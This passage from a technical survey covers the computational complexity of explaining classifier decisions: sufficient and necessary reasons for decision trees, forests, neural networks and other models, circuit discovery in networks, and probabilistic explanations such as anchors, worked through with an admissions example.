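2. If r is positive, test q. If q is negative, test p, and output "yes" only if p is positive.
3. If r and q are both positive, test p, and output "yes" only if p is positive.

Take the instance where all three features are positive. Its sufficient sets are exactly the dominating sets. For example, {p} is not sufficient because r and q could both be negative, and the tree would then output "no" in step 1. In general, if a set neither contains a point nor has an arrow to it, that point and all its predecessors can be negative, in which case the tree outputs "no". The tree is quick to build because it has one main branch and a short side branch for each point. A fast method for finding smallest reasons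 in trees would therefore also find smallest dominating sets.

### Why networks are harder still

The hardness proofs for networks use the translation described earlier, from Boolean circuits to ReLU networks, to turn hard problems about formulas into hard problems about networks.

The proof for the minimum change required uses graphs, which are sets of points connected by lines. A vertex cover is a set of points that touches every line, and deciding whether a graph has one with at most k points is NP-complete. The admissions classifier describes a graph whose points are W, F, E and G and whose lines are the prime implicates W ∨ F, W ∨ E, W ∨ G, F ∨ G and E ∨ G. The classifier admits an applicant exactly when their qualities form a vertex cover. For an applicant with none of the qualities, the smallest change that leads to admission is therefore to gain W and G, the smallest vertex cover.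 The same method turns any other graph into a network.

The Σ2P result for smallest sufficient reasons starts from a problem that Umans proved Σ2P-complete in 2001. The input is a formula in "or of ands" form, one of its terms and a number k, and the problem is to decide whether at most k literals from that term are enough to make the formula true. For the admissions formula, the term WFE and k = 2, the answer is no, because WF, WE and FE each still allow a rejection.

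The applicant with all four qualities has a sufficient set of two features, WG, but G is not in the term WFE. Asking whether that applicant has such a set therefore does not answer the original question.

Barceló and colleagues avoid this by replacing each feature from outside the term with k + 1 copies, here G₁, G₂ and G₃. The new classifier returns yes only if the formula is true for every copy. A set of two features leaves out at least one copy, so G can no longer make such a set sufficient. For example, W and G₁ are not sufficient, because G₂ could be negative. The shortest sufficient reason is now WFE, which has three features, so the answer is correctly no.

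Finding a sufficient reason for a network's decision is still hard, but it is easier than finding the smallest one, because deletion only requires checking whether sets of features are sufficient, not choosing among them.

### Shallow and deep networks

The results in the table do not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the hardness proofs need only a small, fixed number of layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore used parameterized complexity, which treats a quantity k, such as the number of changes allowed, separately from the size of the input.

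A problem with a parameter k is fixed-parameter tractable (in the class FPT) if its running time is a polynomial in the input size multiplied by some function of k. The function can grow very fast, but k must not appear in the exponent of the input size. Vertex cover is in FPT because it takes about 2ᵏ steps multiplied by the size of the graph. The clique problem, which is to find k points that are all connected to one another, is probably not in FPT. For k = 10, the factor 2ᵏ is only 1,024, but a graph with 1,000 points has about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten that could be cliques.

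The clique problem is complete for W[1], the first level of a hierarchy of increasingly hard parameterized problems. Most hardness results in this area assume that FPT and W[1] differ. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies this assumption, but nobody has shown the converse, so the refutation of the hypothesis in October 2026 does not refute the assumption. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses the assumption to recover many of the lower bounds that researchers had based on the hypothesis.

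The result on depth uses a related hierarchy, which *W-Hierarchies Defined by Symmetric Gates* (Fellows, Flum and colleagues, 2008) defines with majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The basic problem is whether a circuit of such gates can output 1 when exactly k of its inputs are 1. At level t, written W(Maj)[t], each path through the circuit passes through at most t large gates, meaning gates with more than a small fixed number of inputs.

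Majority gates are easy to build from ReLU units. If x is the sum of three 0/1 inputs, then relu(x − 1) − relu(x − 2) equals 1 when x is 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. Barceló and colleagues also showed how to convert networks back into majority circuits, as long as the weights do not have too many digits.

They proved that for networks with 3t + 3 layers, the minimum-change question is hard for W(Maj)[t] and belongs to W(Maj)[3t + 7]. The question for 6-layer networks (t = 1) is therefore in W(Maj)[10], while the question for 36-layer networks (t = 11) is hard for W(Maj)[11]. If every level of the hierarchy is strictly larger than the one before, 6-layer networks are more c-interpretable than 36-layer networks. Under the same assumption, networks with 3t + 3 layers are more c-interpretable than those with 9t + 27.

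This theorem is limited evidence about real networks. It doesn't separate 6 layers from 12, because the ranges it gives for them overlap. It also assumes that the hierarchy, which is not well understood, is strict. Fellows and colleagues proved that the hierarchy's first level equals W[1], but could not determine how the higher levels relate to those of the standard hierarchy. Finally, the theorem compares the hardest networks of each depth, so a particular trained network with 36 layers may be easy to explain.

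The theorem also covers only the minimum-change question. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that finding a small sufficient reason is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. The problem is also W[1]-hard when the network's depth, the sizes of its weights and the number of features in the reason are all treated as parameters.

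### Does lower complexity mean more interpretable?

Which model type is easier to explain depends partly on the question asked. According to the table, a perceptron is better than a decision tree for finding the shortest reason, but the tree is better for finding how likely admission is given the GPA. If any sufficient reason will do, neither has an advantage, because deletion is fast for both. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a more general approach as a challenge for future work. Three of them, with Arenas, Baez and colleagues, took a step in this direction in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021), which argues for a general language in which users can write their own questions about a model.

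Another problem is that complexity theory measures time relative to the size of the model, and some functions need far larger models of one type than of another. The earlier classifier that requires 11 positive features out of 21 has a diagram with 121 tests and a perceptron with 21 equal weights, but any decision tree for it needs at least 705,431 tests. Counting completions in polynomial time can still be slow on a model that big. The ranking therefore favours trees because they answer questions quickly relative to their size, but it doesn't account for how large they may have to be.

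The classes are also broad. ReLU networks include those that imitate difficult logical formulas, and networks trained on real data may not resemble these. Some restricted architectures, such as neural additive models, are much easier to explain, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* traces much of the difference to how features interact. Later research added tree ensembles to the comparison and examined which parameters make the hard cases manageable.

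The measure also does not directly assess whether people can understand an explanation. A computer can find the smallest sufficient reason for a decision by a perceptron with 10,000 features almost instantly, but if the reason contains 3,000 of them, no one will learn much from it. Barceló and colleagues present their results as a test of whether a formal measure agrees with common opinion about which models are interpretable, and do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. The measure mostly agrees with common opinion when networks are compared with simpler models, but it does not clearly rank trees against linear models.

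The 2020 paper also covered only explanations of single decisions, and suggested extending the framework to whole models. The ranking of model types can then be quite different. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) found that some explanations of a whole model are easy to compute even when the corresponding explanations of single decisions are hard.

### The cost of finding circuits inside a network

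Sufficient reasons describe which inputs matter, but not how the network uses them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how networks work internally, often by looking for a circuit, a small group of neurons responsible for some behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues applied the same kind of complexity analysis to this search.

A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that produces the same output as the full network with all other neurons removed. It is local if this holds for one input (or a given set of inputs) and global if it holds for every input. The admissions network has three hidden units, relu(W), relu(G) and relu(F + E − 1), and admits when they add up to at least 2. For the applicant with all four qualities, each hidden unit outputs 1, so any two are enough. But no two are enough for every applicant. For example, the full network admits the applicant who lacks only the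 GPA, but with only the units for W and G it would reject them.

Adolfi and colleagues also studied several related questions:

- **Ablation:** can removing at most k neurons change the output?
- **Clamping:** can fixing at most k neurons at a given value change the output?
- **Patching:** can replacing the activity of at most k neurons with their activity on another input produce that input's output?
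- **Necessary circuits:** is there a set of at most k neurons that shares a member with every sufficient circuit?
- **Robustness:** does the output stay the same after the removal of any k neurons from a given group?

A necessary circuit is a hitting set for the sufficient circuits, much as a necessary reason is a minimal hitting set for the sufficient reasons. Most of these questions turned out to be hard:

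| Question | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit of at most k neurons | NP-complete | Σ2P-complete |
| Ablation, clamping or patching | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ2P |
| Necessary circuit | NP-hard, in Σ2P | NP-hard, in Σ2P |
| Robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π2P |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | P | open |

Finding a small sufficient circuit for one input is NP-complete, whereas finding a smallest sufficient reason for a network is Σ2P-complete. The difference arises because checking a circuit on one input takes a single run, while checking a set of features requires ruling out every completion that would change the decision. Finding a global circuit also requires accounting for all inputs, which raises its complexity to Σ2P.

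Most of these problems remain hard even when the network is shallow and both its weights and the circuit are small. For many of them, Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of approximation, including fast algorithms that find a circuit arbitrarily close in size to the smallest. The robustness problem is easier if the group of neurons is small, because one can test every subset. For 20 neurons and a single input, this takes about a million runs of the network.

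Deleting features one at a time always gives a minimal sufficient set, because adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. The same procedure may not work for neurons, because adding a neuron to a sufficient circuit can change the output. For example, two neurons may cancel each other out, so that both can be removed together but neither can be removed alone. The procedure would then keep both. The paper leaves open whether there is a fast way to find a minimal sufficient circuit of any size for one input.

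They therefore proposed a weaker goal, the quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one known neuron whose removal changes the output, though other neurons may be superfluous. Such a circuit can be found by removing neurons one by one until the output changes, then putting the last one back. For the applicant with all four qualities, removing the unit for F and E leaves a total of 2, so the network still admits. Removing the unit for G as well leaves 1, so the network rejects. The units for W and G therefore form a quasi-minimal circuit, in which the unit for G is the one known to be necessary.

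Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain the mixed results of existing tools. The automated method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 tests components one at a time and removes those whose removal has little effect on the network's behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why some circuits contain unnecessary parts or match the network only on the test inputs. The explanation is plausible, but worst-case results cannot prove that hardness caused any particular failure. Trained networks could have a structure that makes good circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far suggest otherwise.

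Their proofs cover multilayer perceptrons, which are a component of the transformers behind large language models. The results are therefore also relevant to searches for circuits of individual neurons in those models. More recent work, such as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), aims to automate the discovery of circuits with provable guarantees.

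## Trees, forests and other models, 2020 to 2026

The path from a decision tree's first test to a leaf can be longer than necessary and can include features that had nothing to do with the outcome. Trees nonetheless have a reputation for being easy to interpret, because anyone can read the tests that led to a decision.

### Redundant features on a tree's path

The admissions tree tests W and then G, and goes on to F and E only if exactly one of the first two is positive. An applicant who lacks only the GPA therefore follows the path W, ¬G, F, E to "admit". This path is misleading as an explanation because it includes the missing GPA among the grounds for admission, although a missing GPA never helps an applicant under this classifier. The only sufficient reason for this admission is WFE. The applicant with W and F but neither E nor G also follows a path of four features, although ¬E¬G is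 enough to guarantee rejection. Six of the tree's eight paths contain at least one redundant feature, and eight of the sixteen possible applicants follow one of those six.

Every tree for this classifier has at least one path with a redundant feature, however its tests are arranged. The applicant who lacks only the GPA has only one sufficient reason, WFE, and the applicant who lacks only work experience has only one, FEG. If neither applicant's path had a redundant feature, the two paths would be WFE and FEG, and an applicant with all four qualities would match both. That is impossible because each applicant follows a single path through a tree.

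Paths in larger trees can have many more redundant features. The earlier classifier outputs "yes" if the first of 40 features is positive or the other 39 all are. One tree for it tests those 39 in order and moves to the first feature as soon as one of them is negative. If only the last of the 39 is negative, the path contains all 40 features, and 39 of them are redundant because the first is sufficient alone. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) recounts a 2020 result by Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva that there is no limit to how many redundant features a path can have. The 2021 paper's own example is a small tree that recognizes Cattleya orchids. For one flower, the path has four features, but two of them (fragrant flowers and a sympodial growth pattern) are enough.

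The deletion algorithm removes the redundancy quickly. A set of features is sufficient if it contradicts the path to every leaf of the other class. The admissions tree has five such paths to "reject": ¬W¬G, W¬G¬F, W¬GF¬E, ¬WG¬F and ¬WGF¬E. For the applicant who lacks only the GPA, the algorithm starts with the path W, ¬G, F, E:

1. Without ¬G, the set is WFE. This contradicts all five paths, so ¬G goes.
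2. Without W, the set is FE, which is compatible with ¬W¬G, so W stays.
3. Without F, the set is WE, which is compatible with W¬G¬F, so F stays.
4. Without E, the set is WF, which is compatible with W¬GF¬E, so E stays.

Each check takes one pass over the tree, so the whole procedure takes polynomial time. Starting from the path always gives a sufficient reason that contains only conditions from that path. Starting from the complete instance also gives a sufficient reason, but it may include features that are not tested on the path.

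A single reason without redundant features can still give a narrow view of the decision. Audemard and colleagues show an MNIST image for which a decision tree's output has 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons, and the two they display differ on many pixels. They suggest summarizing the reasons by each feature's "explanatory importance", the share of sufficient reasons that contain it. Computing these shares requires counting, which can be hard, though they found it practical in many cases. The measure can hide differences between features. For the applicant with all four qualities, each feature is in two of the three reasons, so all four score the same, even though F and E are useful only together.

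### Why a vote among trees is harder to explain

A random forest can be hard to explain even if each of its trees is easy to explain. Suppose one tree admits applicants with the GPA, a second admits first-time applicants, and a third admits everyone who has applied before. Exactly one of the last two trees votes "admit" for any applicant, so the GPA alone settles the majority vote. Examining the trees separately doesn't show this, because the second and third trees could each still vote "reject" with the GPA fixed. They can't both reject the same applicant, since the second rejects only people who have applied before and the third rejects only first-time applicants. To check whether a set of features settles the decision, one therefore has to look for leaves in different trees that the same applicant could reach.

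When the number of trees is not limited, checking whether a set of features is sufficient for a forest's decision is coNP-hard, even if the set is empty. Any "or of ands" formula can be turned into a forest with one small tree for each term, plus extra trees that always vote "yes", one fewer than the number of terms. The admissions formula WG ∨ WFE ∨ FEG gives three trees and two that always admit, so an applicant who satisfies just one term gets three votes out of five. The empty set is sufficient for a "yes" decision exactly when the formula is always true, and deciding whether such a formula is always true is coNP-complete.

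Izza and Marques-Silva showed in 2021 that deciding whether a set of features is a sufficient reason for a random forest's decision is DP-complete. A DP question combines an NP question with a coNP one. Here, the coNP question is whether the set guarantees the decision, and the NP question is whether dropping any one of its features would allow a different decision. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues proved in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2022) that checking only whether the set guarantees the decision is coNP-complete.

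Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a forest is Σ2P-complete. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) found a gap in Audemard and colleagues' earlier proof of this and gave a new proof. The new proof also covers weighted votes, so it applies to boosted trees.

### What SAT solvers achieve

A SAT solver decides whether a logical formula can be true, and a forest is easy to write as such a formula. Each tree gets an extra variable that may be true only if the tree votes against the decision. Another constraint requires more than half of these variables to be true. In the earlier three-tree forest for admissions, one tree tests W, one tests G and one tests F and E. Fixing W and G at + prevents the first two trees from voting "reject", so at most one of the extra variables can be true. The formula then has no solution, which proves that WG is sufficient.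 If F and E are fixed instead, the solver can set W and G to −, which gives two votes to reject, so FE is not sufficient.

Izza and Marques-Silva pointed out that a sufficient reason is then a minimal set of feature values that contradicts the rest of the formula. SAT tools routinely extract such sets, so researchers could apply existing algorithms to forests. According to Audemard and colleagues, the 2021 experiments showed that this approach can be efficient in practice despite the worst-case result.

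*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) puts random forests and other tree ensembles in a middle group of models, for which finding one sufficient reason is hard in theory but efficient in practice with existing encodings. For a few other families, the problem is hard in theory and existing algorithms are also slow on large models. Later experiments support this classification of tree ensembles. In 2026, computing the conjunctive counterfactuals of Ignatiev and colleagues, which requires finding both a necessary and a sufficient reason, took about two seconds on average for boosted trees.

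### Majoritary reasons

Audemard and colleagues also proposed the majoritary reason, an explanation for forests that can be computed without a solver. It is a set of the instance's feature values that guarantees the votes of a majority of the trees, each considered separately, and that loses this property if any value is removed. Any such set also guarantees the forest's decision.

A greedy algorithm finds one by trying to drop each feature in turn and counting how many trees still have a guaranteed vote. Since checking a single tree is quick, the running time is at most proportional to the number of features times the size of the forest.

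The disadvantage of majoritary reasons is that they can contain redundant features. In the forest where the GPA determines the decision, the sufficient reason for a first-time applicant with the GPA is G alone. The only majoritary reason is FG, because G guarantees only one tree's vote and F is needed to guarantee a second. In the worst case, every majoritary reason for a decision can have arbitrarily many more features than any sufficient reason.

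In the experiments, however, majoritary reasons were generally slightly shorter than the sufficient reasons that the solver found. Every majoritary reason contains a sufficient reason, but a search for any one sufficient reason may return a longer one. Finding a smallest majoritary reason is NP-complete, one level lower in the polynomial hierarchy than finding a smallest sufficient reason. To search for smallest majoritary reasons, Audemard and colleagues used an optimizing solver that can return its best result so far at any time. This typically gave the shortest explanations of all, while finding smallest sufficient reasons often took too much computation.

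So majoritary reasons save time, usually without making the explanation longer, but some of the features listed may be unnecessary. Running the deletion algorithm on a majoritary reason with a SAT solver guarantees that every remaining feature is needed.

### When one decision is easier to explain than the other

Finding a sufficient reason for either decision takes polynomial time for linear, naive Bayes and monotone classifiers. For linear and naive Bayes models, sorting the features by their contributions is enough, as described earlier. For a monotone classifier, checking whether a set of features is sufficient takes one run of the model, with every feature outside the set at its worst value for the decision.

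Cooper and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers*, showed what such families have in common. They considered families that are closed under fixing features, meaning that fixing some features of a classifier gives another member of the family. For these, one can find a sufficient reason for a positive decision in polynomial time exactly when one can test in polynomial time whether a classifier always outputs "yes". The deletion algorithm finds a reason by running this test once per feature. Conversely, a fast way to find reasons also provides the test. One can choose any instance and, if its class is "yes", find a sufficient reason, which is the empty set exactly when the classifier always outputs "yes".

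Explaining a negative decision requires the opposite test, whether the classifier always outputs "no", and this can be much easier or much harder. It is easy for an "or of ands" formula, because each term can be checked separately. For example, ¬E¬G guarantees rejection under WG ∨ WFE ∨ FEG because every term includes E or G. Positive decisions are harder to explain, because several terms can together guarantee a "yes" when none does so alone. Under FG ∨ ¬FW, for example, every applicant with W and G gets a "yes", but F determines which term is true. Finding a sufficient reason for a positive decision therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP.

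Cooper and Marques-Silva found the reverse for submodular scores, where an improvement counts for less if other features are already good. In their example, a bank scores couples who apply for a loan. The larger salary counts in full and the smaller one in part, say half, so a salary of 30,000 adds 30,000 points for a couple with no other income but 15,000 if the partner earns more. The couple also get points if the older partner is above one age limit or the younger is below another.

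Fixed features explain why the bank granted a loan if the lowest possible score given those features is still above the threshold. They explain a refusal if the highest possible score is still below it. A submodular score can be minimized in polynomial time, but maximizing one is NP-hard. Both are easy with four features, but in larger models of this kind refusals are harder to explain than approvals, and they are probably the decisions people most want explained.

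Necessary reasons are easy or hard to compute for the same model families as sufficient reasons, so asking "why not?" instead of "why?" does not avoid the difficulty.

### Nearest neighbours and additive models

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and gives a new instance the majority class of its k closest stored examples. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) shows that the computational difficulty of explaining its decisions depends on k and the distance measure. The paper has several positive results for straight-line distance, but it also proves that for any fixed k of at least 3, checking a sufficient set can be coNP-complete and finding a smallest one can be Σ2P-complete.

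The value of k matters, for example, when features are yes/no and distance is the number of features that differ. If k = 1, one can set all the free features to match each stored example from the other class in turn, and check whether that example is now the closest. No other values would bring the instance closer to that example relative to the rest. If k = 3, two examples from the other class must be among the closest three, and the free features cannot always match both.

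Additive models apply a separate function to each feature and add up the results. People often consider them interpretable because they can plot each feature's contribution. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found in *Additive Models Explained* that how hard it is to compute explanations for these models depends on the values the features can take. If each feature has a short list of possible values, finding a smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial time, whatever the functions are. An algorithm can try every value of each feature to find its largest and smallest contributions, then sort the features as for a perceptron.

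With real-valued features, or whole numbers from a very large range, this works only if the functions are easy to minimize and maximize, as splines (smooth curves made of simple polynomial pieces) are. If the functions are neural networks, even checking whether a set of features is sufficient becomes coNP-hard. Each network takes only one number as input, but a number with many digits can encode the answers to many yes/no questions. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz find no such dependence on the input values for decision trees, tree ensembles or ordinary neural networks.

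### Which quantities have to be small

Parameterized complexity can also show which quantities have to be small for problems on trees and forests to be tractable. FPT keeps the parameter k out of the exponent of the input size n. The larger class XP allows running times such as nᵏ, which are polynomial for any fixed k but quickly become impractical as k grows. If a problem is still NP-hard when k is a constant, limiting k to that constant does not make the problem tractable.

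Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, and Bassan, Amir and colleagues studied how this applies to trees and forests. The table combines their results:

| Problem | One tree | Forest | Forest, fixed number of trees | Forest, fixed tree size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient set | P | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| Find one sufficient reason | P | coNP-hard | P | coNP-hard |
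| Minimum change required | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ2P-complete | NP-complete | Σ2P-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

Limiting the size of the trees does not reduce the complexity class of any of these problems, because they can already be hard for formulas whose terms have only three literals. The translation from formulas to forests turns each of these terms into a tree with three tests.

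Limiting the number of trees makes it feasible to check a proposed sufficient set by trying every combination of one leaf from each tree. Any counterexample to the set must reach one of these combinations. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, while 100 such trees have 10²⁰⁰.

This exponential growth is probably unavoidable in general. Two leaves are compatible if their paths do not require opposite values of the same feature, and an applicant can reach a set of leaves if every pair in it is compatible. Searching for such a set is a version of the clique problem, with leaves as points and compatible pairs as connections. Bassan and colleagues proved that checking a sufficient set is complete for coW[1] when the parameter is the number of trees. The class coW[1] is the counterpart of W[1] for questions where a "no" answer has the certificate. So unless FPT equals W[1],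 no algorithm can keep the number of trees out of the exponent on the input size. The problem becomes fixed-parameter tractable if the number of leaves per tree is also bounded.

Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better for explanation than many shallow ones. This advice applies only to small forests, because 100 trees with just two leaves each give about 10³⁰ combinations of leaves. Practical work on large forests still depends on solvers that avoid checking most combinations.

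Combining linear models is worse, since an ensemble of two can already be hard to explain. Suppose each feature, when present, adds a given number to a total. One model votes "yes" if the total is at least 11, and the other votes "yes" if the total is at most 11, so both vote "yes" only if it is exactly 11. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 8, the first and third features add up to 11. Deciding whether some selection from a long list of large numbers adds up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is Σ2P-hard with only five linear models.

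The subset-sum argument needs numbers with many digits, as does the earlier result on counting for perceptrons. If the weights are small whole numbers and there are few models, an algorithm can track every combination of totals. The two-model result may therefore matter little for models with rounded weights.

Limiting the size of the explanation helps less. For a single tree, trying every set of k features will find a sufficient reason of at most that size if one exists, but the problem is W[1]-hard, so the exponent in the running time probably has to grow with k. For a forest, the problem is hard even when k is small, because checking whether the empty set is a sufficient reason is already hard.

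Necessary reasons are easier to compute. If a model has yes/no features and runs quickly, one can flip every set of at most k features and check whether the class changes. With 40 features and k = 3, this takes 10,700 runs.

Ordyniak and colleagues also examined decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules, and decision lists, where the first matching rule applies. Finding even one sufficient reason is coNP-hard for a single decision set with short rules, although such rules look as readable as a tree. A decision set is essentially an "or of ands" formula, and many rules can jointly guarantee a decision. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable when the number of rules is the parameter. The algorithm translates the model into a Boolean circuit and exploits the simple structure of its connections. The same theorem covers small forests of small trees.

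### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) with an algorithm whose exponent grows like n log log n / √(log n), slightly more slowly than the number of variables n. The algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length and also counts the solutions. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refutes the hypothesis.

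Many researchers had used ETH to show that known algorithms were close to the best possible. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow lists several such results. One is that finding a clique of k points in a graph of n points takes time n to a power proportional to k, so trying every group of k points is nearly optimal. These results have lost their support, though Fortnow points out that they may still be true.

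The main hardness results for explaining trees, forests, rule sets, additive models and neural networks do not depend on ETH. They assume that classes such as P and NP differ, or that FPT and W[1] differ. The NP-hardness and Σ2P-hardness results still hold because they concern polynomial time, and the new algorithm is far from polynomial. The W[1]-hardness results also hold because the refutation of ETH does not show that FPT equals W[1].

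The October 2026 bound on listing all the sufficient reasons for a decision did assume ETH, but it still holds under the weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023), which concerns reasons that hold with high probability, also makes a weaker assumption than ETH. It assumes that SAT has no quasi-polynomial algorithm, meaning one whose running time has an exponent that grows only like a power of log n. The new algorithm is much slower than quasi-polynomial, so it does not contradict this assumption.

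The refutation also does not make explanations faster to compute. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Szeider calculated from the refutation paper's settings that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the standard technique in SAT solvers. This technique adds a constraint after each dead end so that the search does not repeat the mistake.

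### A query language for explanations

Most work so far has developed a separate algorithm for each kind of explanation. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) instead offer a language, ExplAIner, in which users can define the explanation they want. It replaces FOIL, a logic that several of the same researchers proposed in 2021. They proved that FOIL cannot express "smallest sufficient reason", even for decision trees. FOIL is also too powerful in other ways, because for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, some fixed FOIL question about trees is hard for that level.

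ExplAIner has four basic relations between partial instances and a model:

- One partial instance is part of another.
- One partial instance fixes no more features than another.
- All completions of a partial instance are positive.
- All completions of a partial instance are negative.

A query can define y as a smallest sufficient reason for admitting applicant x if y is part of x, all completions of y are positive, and no part of x with fewer fixed features has only positive completions. For the applicant with all four qualities, WG meets this definition but WFE does not, because WG fixes fewer features. The language can also express necessary reasons, the minimum change required, and whether a feature is necessary or relevant.

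Any given query needs only a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, however large the model is, if one can check in polynomial time whether all completions of a partial instance are positive, or all negative. This check is possible for decision trees and for circuits that are both deterministic (at most one input of each "or" gate can be true at a time) and decomposable (the inputs of each "and" gate share no features). The ordered decision diagrams that Shih and colleagues compile from Bayesian network classifiers can be written as such circuits, so the language also applies to those classifiers once they are compiled.

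Each call can still take exponential time in the worst case, and some queries are NP-complete even for trees. A related language, Opt-FOIL, finds an explanation instead of testing a proposed one, and needs a number of calls polynomial in the size of the model and the instance. Arenas and colleagues consider this acceptable because the tree-based models in this field are often moderate in size and SAT solvers have handled them well. The guarantee does not extend to random forests or neural networks in general, because checking all completions of a partial instance is already coNP-complete for both.

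## Reasons that hold with high probability, 2018 to 2026

Strict sufficient reasons are often too long to use. In earlier examples, a reason needed nine of sixteen congressional votes, or hundreds of pixels in an image. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) cites psychological research suggesting that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory and relate only four or five interacting ones.

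Much of the length comes from conditions that rule out rare exceptions. In an example from the same paper, it might take six conditions to guarantee that a bank approves a loan. But 98 percent of applicants who meet the two conditions on income and debt would get the loan.

### Anchors

In 2018, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, who had earlier developed LIME, proposed a method that allows exceptions. An anchor is a set of an instance's feature values with high precision, meaning that most instances with those values get the same class. The method only needs to run the model, so it works on any classifier. It estimates precision by sampling and adds features until the estimate passes a threshold, 95 percent by default.

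Suppose an applicant lacks only work experience, and all 16 combinations of features are equally likely. The classifier admits 6 of the 16, so the precision with no features fixed is 3/8. Fixing G raises the precision the most, to 5/8. Adding F raises it to 3/4, and adding E raises it to 1. The search stops at FG if the threshold is 70 percent and at FEG if it is 95 percent. The actual method uses a beam search, which keeps several promising candidates at each step instead of one.

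As Koriche and colleagues note, this search does not guarantee a short anchor. It can always reach the threshold by adding more features, since the complete instance has a precision of 1. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives a simple example. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when exactly one of two particular features is positive, and ignores all the others. Fixing both features determines the class, but fixing either one alone leaves the precision at 1/2, the same as fixing an irrelevant feature. A greedy search therefore cannot distinguish the two relevant features from the rest, and may add every irrelevant feature before it completes the pair. The beam search fails on similar examples.

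### A definition with a threshold

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, turned the idea into an exact definition. Let f be the classifier, x the instance and S a set of features. S is a probabilistic sufficient set at level δ if

Pr[f(z) = f(x) | z and x agree on S] ≥ δ,

where z is a random instance. Wäldchen and colleagues draw z uniformly, so the probability is simply the share of completions that keep the class. At δ = 1, the definition gives the ordinary sufficient sets. It concerns one decision, though *Unifying Formal Explanations* also defines a global version that averages the probability over all instances.

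Allowing very rare exceptions can make an explanation much shorter. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, describe a perceptron with 1,000 features, where the first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1, and the cut-off is 1,250. If all the features are positive, every strict sufficient reason needs the first feature and at least 250 of the others. But if only the first feature is fixed and the others are set at random, about half of those 999 will be positive, and 250 are enough. The first feature alone therefore preserves the decision with a probability above 0.999999.

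The same sensitivity makes δ hard to choose. For the applicant without work experience, two features are enough at δ = 0.75, but three are needed at δ = 0.76. Subercaseaux and colleagues proved that an arbitrarily small increase in δ can multiply the size of the smallest set by a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of features.

### Adding a feature can lower the probability

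A strict sufficient set stays sufficient when more features are added, but a probabilistic one can stop being sufficient. For the same applicant, if only F and E are fixed, the classifier admits anyone with at least one of W and G, so the probability of admission is 3/4. Also fixing W at its actual value, −, lowers the probability to 1/2, because the applicant's lack of work experience counts against admission.

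This breaks the deletion algorithm, which relies on never having to reconsider a feature it has kept. Suppose δ = 0.75 and the algorithm tries the features in the order F, E, G, W:

1. Without F, the set is ¬WEG, with probability 1/2, so F stays.
2. Without E or without G, the probability is also 1/2, so both stay.
3. Without ¬W, the set is FEG, with probability 1, so ¬W goes.

The algorithm stops at FEG. But after removing ¬W, it could also remove F, because EG has a probability of 3/4. A second pass over the features would find this.

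Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that repeated passes are always enough for a monotone classifier such as this one. Suppose a set reaches δ and some smaller part of it does too. If any of the extra features in the larger set has a value that counts against the decision, dropping that feature cannot lower the probability. Otherwise the extra features all favour the decision, so adding all but one of them to the smaller part cannot lower its probability. Either way, the larger set can lose a single feature and still reach δ.

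Without monotonicity, even repeated passes can fail. Arenas and colleagues give an example with three features, all positive in the instance, and δ = 5/8. The tree outputs "yes" unless exactly two features are positive. The empty set reaches 5/8, because five of the eight possible inputs get a "yes". But dropping any single feature from the full instance lowers the probability to 1/2, so the algorithm returns all three features when none are needed.

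### Why the smallest set is so hard to find

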